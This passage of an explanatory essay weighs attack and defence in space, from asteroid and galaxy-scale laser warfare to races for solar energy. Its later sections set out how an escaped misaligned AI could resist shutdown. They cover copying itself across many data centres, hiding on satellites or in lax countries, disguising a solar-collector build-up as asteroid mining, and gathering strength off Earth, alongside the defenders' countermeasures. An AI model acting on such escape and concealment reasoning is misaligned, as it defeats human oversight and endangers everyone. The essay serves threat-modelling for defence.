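The stronger disagreement is about whether the defender would see an attack coming. A fleet would be visible for weeks or months, which would give the defender time to respond. But one ship might release thousands of warheads and decoys from far away, timed to hit everywhere at once. A ship could try to stay dark to avoid detection or accelerate hard to shorten the warning, but doing both would be difficult because a powerful engine is bright.

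The essay *Colder Wars* makes a similar case for first strikes between stars. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on knowing whom to punish, and investigators can often trace a bomb from its fallout. A comet from the victim's own solar system would carry no such evidence of who diverted it. The essay grants that a planet could see attackers from far away, bury its defences and use its oceans to cool powerful lasers, but argues that an attacker could dig lasers into the comet too, and that these would only have to survive until the impact.

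Within our solar system, an attack that sent asteroids or similar objects toward Earth would be slow. An object knocked out of orbit at 40 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 46 years to fall to the Earth's orbit, and one from the middle of the asteroid belt would take about 15 months. An AI that needed to act quickly would have faster weapons, and one that could move asteroids would probably have taken decisive control already.

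### Why war between galaxies is a poor guide

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage in a war between galaxies. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains the argument for a general audience. In the imagined war, two civilisations occupy neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Each uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent.

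The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser beam that combines the power of a whole galaxy, about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in roughly a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is too short for these figures.) The beam would arrive without warning. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away would see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach it. The beam could still hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that had changed course at random.

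Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light could correct their aim on the way, but the defender might see the launch more than 250,000 years before they arrived, and would only have to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships would be even worse for the attacker, because their engines would point at the defender and shine brightly while the ships slowed down.

Millidge concludes that a careful civilisation should live in billions of moving habitats rather than around stars. Attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Wars of conquest would lose more than they gained, so each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first.

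This advantage comes from distance. Suppose a spacecraft dodges by accelerating at 1 cm/s², about a thousandth of Earth's gravity. When Mars is farthest away, a gunner on Earth sees a spacecraft near Mars as it was 22 minutes ago, and a beam takes another 22 minutes to reach it. In those 44 minutes the spacecraft can move 35 km from its expected position. At the Moon's distance, the two delays total 2.6 seconds, and the spacecraft can move about 3 cm. On Earth the delays are too short to matter, and cities and power stations can't dodge.

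Millidge thinks attack and defence would be more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. Wiblin adds that people are most vulnerable now, while they all live on one planet with a predictable orbit. *Colder Wars* and Millidge agree that planets are easy to hit. They reach different conclusions mainly because the defenders in Millidge's scenario no longer live on planets.

The analysis also assumes that the two sides are equally capable, and it leaves out hacking, spying and persuasion. A misaligned AI might be much more capable than its opponents and would probably use all three. It would start inside the defenders' computers, so it would not have to cross any distance.

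### An AI can spread out too

Spreading out may help an AI more than it helps people, because copying software is much easier than building a refuge. Suppose an escaped AI has a copy in each of 200 data centres, and people have a 99% chance of shutting down each copy. If the shutdown attempts are independent, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. People would have to raise their chance of shutting down each copy to 99.9% to cut this to 18%.

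A surviving copy of the AI would not necessarily be dangerous, because it might not control anything. A file on a forgotten disk does nothing until it runs on suitable chips, and the AI would then have to start again against people who knew about it. The AI would be much harder to defeat if enough copies survived to keep running companies, factories or weapons.

The copies would also share weaknesses. A test that exposed one could expose all of them, and they would all need electricity and one of a few kinds of chip. If governments could trace every large cluster of chips, they might be able to shut down most of the copies together, a common-cause failure that would work in people's favour. The countries that owned the clusters would have to act at about the same time.

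An AI running on satellites would be harder to shut off, because it would have its own power supply and nobody could walk in and unplug it. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 AI chip, and Google's Project Suncatcher aims to run AI on groups of solar-powered satellites. Still, everyone would know where the satellites were, a missile could reach them in minutes, and no technician could replace a failed part. For now, an ordinary data centre in a friendly or careless country would be a much better place for an AI to hide.

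### A race to grow in the solar system

An AI that left the Earth could eventually have far more energy than anyone who stayed. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how quickly machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun, with the first collectors powering the mining for the next. They assumed that turning mined material into working collectors would take five years. In their model, the mining took 31 years, and 99% of the material came out in the last four.

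A researcher who works on space governance describes three stages at which someone could gain lasting control of the future: control of the Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of the galaxy. The researcher guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the outcome and the second nearly all the rest.

A small lead could become very large in the second stage. In the researcher's model, a project that began with $500 million of solar collectors would have about 80 times as many after four years. A rival starting then would need $40 billion to catch up. The leader might also pass for an asteroid-mining company, since thin panels turned edge-on to the Earth are hard to see. The researcher thought there was only about a 20% chance that this disguise could work, and that even then it wouldn't work for long.

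One reader replied that the doubling time matters far more than the details of the plan. Mercury has a mass of about 3.3 × 10²³ kg, so an industry that began with 10⁹ kg of equipment would have to double about 48 times to match that mass. This would take 48 years if it doubled every year, or four years if it doubled every month. Starting with a thousandth of the equipment would add ten doublings, which would take ten months at the faster rate.

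Monthly doubling would be very hard in space, because moving material between asteroids can take months. If a six-month delay again limited doubling to once every 3.1 months, the 48 doublings would take over 12 years. Putting 10⁹ kg of starting equipment into orbit would also take about 6,700 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each, or 18 years of daily launches, so an AI would do better to start with less and accept the extra doublings.

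The same reader's more basic objection was that machines that could copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth, where materials and repairs are close at hand. Everyone who had them would already be racing to grow, because a year's delay would be disastrous. The researcher answered that a weaker country might still overtake the others by investing in space while they competed on Earth. That is possible, but another reader pointed out that most of the technology does not exist. Developing it quickly would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and such an effort would be hard to keep secret.

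*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that the defenders might not even try to settle space. A friendly AI would probably work for an army, a police force or a company, which might have no authority or wish to do so. A hostile AI would have no such limits and could build up its strength far away before returning. For the first few years, though, Earth would still have far more industry, and a cheap projectile could wreck a large, fragile structure in space. The defenders would have to find the structure, agree that it was dangerous and fire while they still had the advantage.
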